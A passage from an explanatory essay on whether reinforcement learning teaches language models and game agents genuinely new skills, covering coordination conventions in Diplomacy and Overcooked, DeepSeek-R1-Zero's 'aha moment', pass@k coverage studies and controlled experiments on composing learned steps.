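Blind spots arise in games with a winner and a loser. Cooperation adds a different problem, because a strategy can be perfect with one partner and useless with another. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor and each chooses a side, left or right from a fixed viewpoint. Each gains a point if they pass without colliding:

| | Other person goes left | Other person goes right |
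|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent goes left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent and its partner each follow one of two passing rules, A or B, and score when their rules match. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither player can gain by switching rules alone.

Now suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself and both choose A with probability *q*. Choosing A earns *q* on average and choosing B earns 1 − *q*. If *q* starts at 0.51, A earns slightly more, so training pushes *q* towards 1, whereas if *q* starts at 0.49, training pushes it towards 0. Which convention the agent learns therefore depends on chance, and both earn a perfect score in self-play. If people follow B, an agent that learned A scores zero with them, and more self-play will not correct this.

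A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, works differently. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads half the time averages zero whatever the opponent does. More generally, if u(x, y) is the first player's expected score from strategies *x* and *y*, the minimax theorem states that

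max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

A strategy that achieves the maximum on the left guarantees at least *v* against every opponent, including people with unfamiliar habits. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, then (x, y′) is one too. In the corridor, by contrast, combining A from one equilibrium with B from the other produces a collision.

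*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to illustrate how a human player's mistakes affect a program's score. The mistakes raise the score from an expected 3 points to 7 in the zero-sum game, but lower it from an expected 8 to 1 in the cooperative game.

The minimax guarantee holds only for a program that has reached an equilibrium, and KataGo had not. In principle, the guarantee protects against unfamiliar conventions, but self-play in practice can still leave blind spots.

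Zero-sum games with more than two players lack this protection, because two players can gain together at a third's expense. To do so they have to coordinate, and several incompatible ways of coordinating may be stable.

### Diplomacy and Overcooked

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all give their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, so allies have to guess which attack to support.

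In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the agent DORA by self-play without human data. In a zero-sum, two-player variant of the game, DORA averaged 78% of the available score against top human players after a statistical adjustment for luck. But an opponent trained specifically against DORA won 90.5% of games, so DORA had blind spots even in this variant.

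SearchBot had learned from human games. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If the two agents were equally strong, the single agent would get 14.3% of the score.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

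DORA does slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while SearchBot is almost helpless among DORAs. Weakness alone cannot explain both results. The comparison between two training runs that used the same method without human data is even more informative. Each agent did badly among copies of the other, which suggests that the runs had settled on different conventions. AlphaZero's runs also settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez, but a chess player does not need the opponent to share that choice.

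DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that had learned from human games, so a strong player can sometimes overcome the handicap of unfamiliar conventions.

Carroll and colleagues found a similar gap in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. Self-play agents played very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a network that imitated human players.

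Human mistakes explain only part of the drop. An agent trained with the same imitator scored much higher with it, so better teamwork was possible. In tests with real people, agents trained with a model of human play also did better than self-play agents in most kitchen layouts, though the pattern was weaker.

### Adding human data

Starting from human play can lead training to a more compatible equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another Diplomacy agent that began with networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate moves from human-like play. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's result, but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Human data had made it compatible only with players that shared the human conventions.

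A human starting point alone may not last, since self-play can drift away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a pull towards human play throughout training. Their method maximises

u(π) − λ·D_KL(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and τ is a policy that imitates people. The term D_KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the cost of departing. When the search has settled, the probability of each action *a* is roughly proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its estimated value.

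In the corridor game, suppose people choose B 90% of the time. If the agent estimates that A and B are equally valuable, it follows the human habit and chooses B just as often. If A is worth one point more and λ is 1, the agent still chooses B about 77% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it almost always chooses A. The final agent, Diplodocus, modeled other players with a range of λ values but used a low one itself, so it could predict human play without copying its weaknesses.

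The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Some remedies for private conventions do not need human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several conventions, and in one Overcooked kitchen the agent scored higher with human partners than an expert human did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and its method outperformed earlier ones in a study with 73 people.

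Varying the self-play partners helps less, however, if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. The self-play partners all made onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoiled a human partner's tomato soup. A person may dislike onions, which the reward does not reflect.

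### Learning with nothing to pull it towards human habits

Learning without human data can still lead to familiar strategies, as when AlphaZero rediscovered common chess openings. But where the reward does not distinguish between options, training does not favour the human one. The agent may circle in a lagoon, make only onion soup or settle on a signal that means nothing to others. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

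Language is the clearest case. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents trained from scratch by self-play, with a free channel for messages, would almost certainly not end up using English, because many other codes would work equally well. If a learner does use English, human text explains that choice much better than the reward for completing the task.

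## Looking for the behaviour in a language model before reinforcement learning

A language model may have learned to check its work, or to start again after a mistake, from human text. That text contains many examples of both, so the training-data objection applies again. Outsiders can rarely search the pretraining text, but they can often sample from the base model. If the base model already checks its work, reinforcement learning did not introduce that behaviour, although it may have made it more frequent or more useful.

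### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its "aha moment"

Much of this work concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero or smaller models trained in a similar way. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. The prompt template contained instructions to reason first and then answer. Fixed rules computed the reward, which gave equal weight to a correct answer and to separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned.

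The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a variant of PPO, which trained the hide-and-seek agents. Instead of using a critic, it compares several answers to the same question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and answer *i*, with reward r_i, received the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format reward is ignored. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

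Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers had removed pretraining passages that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or solution, but they acknowledge that this cannot catch paraphrases. The model also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the pretraining data cutoff. This is better evidence against memorised answers, although the model could still have learned the methods from text.

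Its answers also grew much longer during training. One intermediate version, partway through solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, wrote "wait" three times, added "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops problem-solving strategies by itself. They counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that these became five to seven times as common during training.

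Some of that increase probably reflects longer answers, since the list includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long argument. In a comparison on 500 mathematics questions, discussed below, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. The two measurements used different questions, so they can't be combined exactly, and it is unclear from them whether reflective words became more common per sentence.

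The word "wait" is a clearer case, because it was almost absent early in training and its use rose sharply after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in answer length and accuracy to this change. The higher limit may therefore explain at least part of the apparent moment of insight.

According to the same paper's appendix, the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning, which is the premise of the training-data objection. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so people may not have written all the examples.

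### Finding self-reflection in the base model

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself and base models from the Qwen and Llama families on 500 questions from the MATH dataset. They searched the answers for phrases that suggest self-reflection, such as "check again" and "re-evaluate", and had another language model judge each answer. They counted an answer as self-reflective only if both methods detected it, because each alone produced false positives. Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, produced some self-reflective answers.

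Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in one answer about Pascal's triangle, then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. The reward therefore cannot have created the wording or the habit of starting over, so the "aha moment" is poor evidence that reinforcement learning produced a new strategy.

The wording is also an unreliable sign of self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of the training in which a model developed complex self-correction but never announced an "aha moment".

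Liu and colleagues also asked whether reflection made DeepSeek-R1-Zero more accurate. For each question that had prompted reflection, they drew 100 answers and compared those with reflection to those without. The reflective answers were no more accurate than the others on nearly half of the questions. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect mostly when its reasoning has already gone wrong, and the researchers note that reflection could have helped exploration during training.

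In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by cutting the reasoning off at different points and measuring how much the answer changed. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of task, and on 19 of them the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. On some tasks, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. A rise in reflective text is therefore not enough to explain a rise in accuracy, even when both happen in the same training run.

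The algorithm can also lengthen answers in a way unrelated to reasoning. As usually implemented, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division and trained a small Qwen model. Its answers still got longer as its score improved, but they stopped growing when the score levelled off, and its wrong answers were much shorter than with ordinary GRPO.

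Measuring a base model fairly is hard because it continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 24.2% with the prompt template its developers use and 33.1% with no template. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 42.1%. The gain is 17.9 points over the first baseline and 9.0 over the second, so about half of the apparent improvement made up for an unsuitable prompt.

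### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If reinforcement learning works on habits that are already present, models with different habits should improve by different amounts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

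Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of similar size, both started with low scores. After the same training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed four behaviours more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

That correlation could have had many causes, since the two models differ in much more than these behaviours. The researchers therefore taught Llama the behaviours by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, provided the solutions showed the same behaviours. When the reasoning was left out of the solutions or replaced by filler of the same length,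 Llama scored about 30–35%.

Reinforcement learning amplified only some of the behaviours in the examples. In the version of Llama that had learned all four behaviours, backtracking and checking became more frequent, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less frequent.

More general text had a similar effect. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours and had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama again learned Countdown about as well as Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text without the behaviours brought little improvement.

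This is some of the best evidence for the training-data objection, because the researchers changed the text and then observed a change in what reinforcement learning achieved. It supports a version of the objection in which the text demonstrates general habits, not solutions to the test problems. It does not show that reward could never have produced backtracking in Llama, because each run lasted only 250 steps. The hide-and-seek agents might also have looked incapable of using ramps if their training had stopped early.

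Liu and colleagues also found that the results of reinforcement learning depended on pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised the same Llama model's average on the mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. Continuing the model's pretraining on mathematical text, and then on questions joined to their answers, lowered its average to 0.14%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 20.7%. A low score before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the relevant skills.

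### What the theory allows

A simple calculation shows how a base model could limit what reinforcement learning achieves. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

E[r(y)] − β·D_KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer *y*, and β sets the size of the penalty for distance from the base model, π_base. A penalty of the same form kept the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus close to human play.

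At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(y) − β·log(π*(y) / π_base(y)) to be the same for every answer that the policy can give. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the good answer's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

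| Probability in the base model | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 0.00002 |
| 0 | 0 |

The last row is the basis for the claim that reinforcement learning cannot leave the base model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Taken literally, this claim excludes almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so its support includes nearly every possible text. Exact zeros arise mainly from sampling settings that discard the least likely tokens. When researchers debate whether an answer was "in" the base model, it is more useful to ask whether the answer was probable enough for training to find.

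The middle row depends heavily on the settings. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a β of 0.001, which would make the multiplier e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 400 digits. Its developers also replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the latest version every 400 steps. Each replacement lets the multiplier apply again. With β at 0.1, an answer with an initial probability of 10⁻⁹ would reach about 0.33 at the second optimum and more than 0.999 at the third.

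Some recipes have no penalty. Liu and colleagues set β to zero. They reason that the penalty exists mainly to protect learned reward models, which become unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that a rule that checks answers does not have this problem. Without the penalty, the formula no longer applies. Any policy that always earns the full reward is optimal, and the base model matters only as the starting point for training.

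The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all answers, so training on one question changes the answers to others. An answer can become more probable even if the model never produced it during training.

### Sampling from oneself

In practice, the tighter limit is which answers the model happens to sample. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training questions about 1.6 times and sampled 16 answers each time, or roughly 26 answers per question. An answer whose probability starts at 0.001 and stays there has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing among those 26. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the chance is about one in 40 million. Most of the model's improvement on hard questions must therefore have come from practice on other questions, or from solutions that were already fairly common.

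AlphaGo Zero's tree search and exploration noise helped it find good moves that its network rated as improbable. RLVR normally has neither.

Forcing a language model to try improbable tokens would help less than it does in Go. Even random games of Go have a winner to learn from, whereas random words almost never form a correct solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to explain why RLVR might stay close to the base model. Pretraining enables the model to find rewarded answers among an enormous number of possible texts, but answers that stray from what it learned in pretraining are usually nonsense, and the model learns to avoid them.

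### How pass@k works

To test whether RLVR goes beyond the base model, Yue and colleagues used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. At *k* = 1, the average is ordinary accuracy. At large *k*, it mostly measures the share of problems that a model can solve at all, however rarely.

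The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0%.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model has the higher average with 14 or more. Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern because it maximises average reward, so large gains on some problems can outweigh the complete loss of others.

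### Evidence that training narrows coverage

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models usually scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them at large *k*. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained one at *k* = 128.

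The researchers followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training with GRPO. "New problems" in the table are problems from the same collection that the model had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
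| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also listed which problems each model had solved at least once. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved all but one of these.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's reasoning would have been unusual for the base model. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the model better at choosing reasoning paths it already had, and adds no new ones.

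The perplexity test covers only two AIME problems, and averaging over tokens can hide an important but unlikely one. In a 1,000-token answer, replacing a token that has probability 1 under the base model with one that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution could therefore have an ordinary perplexity and still depend on a step that the base model would almost never take.

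The crossover is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On the MATH500 benchmark, the base model scored 96.2% at pass@256, and the models trained with each of the six algorithms the researchers compared scored slightly higher, from 96.4% to 97.4%. Some of them also scored slightly higher than the base model on the new problems in the collection used above. The decline was clearer after further training.

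Less varied output explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, the model still fell behind the base model at large *k*. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model, with β at 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising if staying close to the base model preserves its range.

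Distillation, in which a model trains on the answers of a stronger one, extended what a model could do in a test where reinforcement learning did not. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every *k*.

### Objections to large k

A model can reach the right number by luck, and its chances rise with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rare successes. On the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge, compared with four of six for the trained model. These numbers are small, but they suggest that guessing does not explain the base model's successes. Luck is less of a concern in programming,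 where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

A deeper objection is that one success in hundreds of attempts is a strange definition of ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts, but they reply that the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024, which is a practical number to run. This is a fair reply to the comparison with random typing, but someone still has to recognise the one correct answer among the failures, so a model that is right 90% of the time has a practical ability that a model with a 2% success rate lacks.

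A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem unsolvable for a model if all 128 attempts fail. By a standard statistical rule, this shows only that the success rate is probably below 3/128, or about 2.3%. Suppose a solution needs five independent steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so it will probably fail all 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of getting all five right becomes about 17%.

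Wang and colleagues describe this as a new capability that grows out of old skills. Yue's group could describe the same change as better use of paths that were already there, because 0.24% is not zero. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new capability, and that depends on what someone wants to know. The rise from 0.24% to 17% matters most for predicting what a model will do when deployed. The 30% success rate on each step is more informative about whether text supplied the underlying skills, a question that experiments with controlled pretraining data can test directly.

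### Longer training and misleading rewards

Most of these studies used a few hundred training steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that it does. They trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and report gains even on problems where the starting model had failed every attempt.

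This is a counterexample to the idea that trained models never solve anything new in practice. However, the starting model's failure on every attempt only limits how high its success rate could be, and does not prove that the solutions were absent. Training duration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because coverage fell as training went on in the Qwen run above. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since a model that already solves most problems of some kind has few new ones to gain and more to lose.

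*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports that Qwen mathematics models improved substantially even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers, while models from other families mostly did not. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so if it raises accuracy, the ability must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

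One explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining text included the benchmark problems and their answers. Almost any training might then help by pushing the model towards a style of answer in which it recalls them. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models scored about 60% higher with no template than with the traditional prompt of four worked examples. They suspect that the developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to answers, so a bare question resembles the training text. Even if they did, that would not prove that the test questions themselves were in the data. A random reward could also work by reinforcing a useful habit the model already favours.

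In either case, a score that rises during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward. As a control, investigators can repeat the training with random rewards. They can also test the model on problems written after its pretraining data ended, and repeat the experiment on another family of models. Much of the research on RLVR, including most of the studies in this section, relies heavily on Qwen.

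### Where in an answer the gain lies

Comparing scores before and after training does not show what changed within an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a base model and its trained counterpart write answers together. They compared the two models' top choices at each token. Where these differed, they used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else the base model wrote the next token.

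On 120 AIME problems, the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The combination scored 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain with only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. Answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so roughly 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model. Each of these influenced everything the base model wrote after it.

The first borrowed word was always "Alright", because the trained model habitually began with it. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, which was about a third of the gain. The word plausibly steers the base model towards a kind of text in which careful solutions are common, since it is hard to see how the word itself could contain a reasoning strategy. We would expect this effect if pretraining had already supplied much of the skill.

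The rest of the gain was harder to imitate. A rule that inserted "Wait" where the trained model tended to use it cut the score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, words for opening, pausing or re-checking made up less than 3% of the borrowed choices, while about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Training seems to have had less effect on how often the model writes reflective words than on when it checks its work and on many less visible decisions. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-V3-Base could already reflect on its answers but was much less accurate than DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

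Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLVR merely makes the base model's likely answers more likely. They used a sampling method that favours those answers without using any reward. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR in three pairs of models. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on always taking the base model's top choice. The reward had evidently led the trained model to favour some options that the base model ranked lower.

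With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, much as Yue's group would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's own coverage therefore understates what it learned, because its choices led to more solved problems when the base model supplied the variety.

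Zhang's group does not claim that the trained model found reasoning that was unavailable to the base model. The base model did not rank the borrowed tokens first, but it may have ranked them second. Even so, a base model that gives the better option a 40% chance at each of ten critical points will get all ten right only about once in 10,000 attempts. A solution can therefore consist entirely of choices familiar from human text and still be one that the base model would almost never write.

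## Training on known data to tell new skills from old ones

Sampling from a base model can show how often it already does something, but not where it learned to do it. An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts may come from a few passages in the pretraining text, or from a chance combination of abilities that the model learned separately. Researchers need to know what the model trained on to tell these apart, and the surest way to know is to choose the data themselves.

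A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Design a task whose parts a program can generate and check, such as single arithmetic operations.
2. Train a model on the parts, leaving out the skill under study, such as carrying out several operations in a row.
3. Apply reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, so that the model never receives a worked example of the withheld skill.
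4. Test the model on problems that require the skill, and compare it with the model from step 2.

If the model passes the test, demonstrations in the controlled data cannot explain its success. This is stronger evidence of a new skill when the researchers controlled more of the training data. Some pretrain a small model from random parameters, so they control all of its data. Others start with a pretrained model such as Llama and control only the later training, so the model may still draw on human text from its pretraining.

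### Tracing answers to their source

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled all the pretraining data to learn which parts of it reinforcement learning would amplify, but did not withhold a skill. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked problems. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language, so the format of a model's answer showed which set it resembled.

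The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems. During the first pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly, much as Yue's group found with larger models. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable.

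Training did not always favour the format that was most common or most accurate at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. A second model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than the first model.

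A sudden change of style during reinforcement learning can therefore be a choice among styles the model had already learned. But reward did more than select a format, because a model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved. The experiment cannot show whether reward can produce a method missing from the data, because the researchers had not removed any method from it.

### How better single steps make long chains possible

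Reward can make a long solution common just by improving its individual steps, as in the five-step example from Wang and colleagues. For a solution with ten independent steps, raising each step's success rate from 60% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole solution from 0.6% to about 60%.

| Steps | Success at 60% per step | Success at 95% per step | Chance of at least one success in 128 attempts at 60% per step |
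|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 54% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 36% | 0.5% |

Given 128 attempts, a model with the same skill at each step would almost certainly solve the five-step problem and almost certainly fail the twenty-step one, as the last column shows.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on four invented notations. In one, a string such as FWD(ad) stands for a movement along a line, and the letters a to g are the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. To add FWD(ad) and BACK(ef), the model has to decode them as +3 and −33, add them to get −30, and write the result as BACK(ec). The other notations represent rotor positions on a cipher machine, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube.

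The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, with 3,200 examples for each notation, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed on all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%, although this leaves out problems that improved less. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on their steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

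This is good evidence that the models could improve at long problems without rewarded practice on them, but weaker evidence that the skills were new. Number bases, modular arithmetic and Rubik's cube notation are common in human text, even if these exact puzzles are not. The models' average reward also started near zero, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the notation or the required answer format.

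The same training greatly improved Llama and Gemma on operations they had been bad at, but made them less accurate on some they had already mastered. Qwen had fewer such losses.

### When single steps are not enough

Multiplying step accuracies assumes that the model knows to carry out every step. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found a case where a model did not. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". A second function that reverses strings would then turn "tihes" into "sehit".

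A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first solved single-function problems with the function definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to recall what each function did. They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

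| Training in the second stage | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function answers | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the steps were independent, the model should then have solved about 81% of problems combining two functions and 73% of those combining three, but it solved fewer. Longer intermediate strings might explain part of the shortfall. However, when Yuan and colleagues examined the model's failures on three-function problems, they found that more than half of the failed answers ignored the composition. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, this error disappeared,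 and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

That training also helped with chains longer than any the model had practised. Accuracy with four functions rose from 1% to 15%. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. In Yue's experiments, by contrast, base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. Yuan's group also saw the gap shrink on problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve.

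Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same kind of problem did much worse than reinforcement learning, so practice on compositions was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning may have done better because it also makes wrong answers less probable, but the two methods differed in other settings too.

A sceptic can still object that composition was not new to Llama, which had almost certainly seen nested function calls in human-written code. Yuan and colleagues withheld only compositions of their own functions. Fine-tuning on thousands of single-function answers may also have taught the model to stop after one function, in which case reinforcement learning partly restored earlier behaviour. Practising single steps may have been enough for Wang's models because they had no such fine-tuning and their problems looked like ordinary sums with several terms.

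However, the model could also apply what it learned beyond strings. Practice on string compositions raised accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35% when the model had first learned the basic Countdown skills, but a version without those skills failed completely.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it has seen no examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had been fine-tuned on two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the individual skills but had seen no two-part examples did not improve at all. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result. Starting difficulty could explain the difference, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, and these are more likely on the two-function problems Yuan's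 model practised on than on longer ones.

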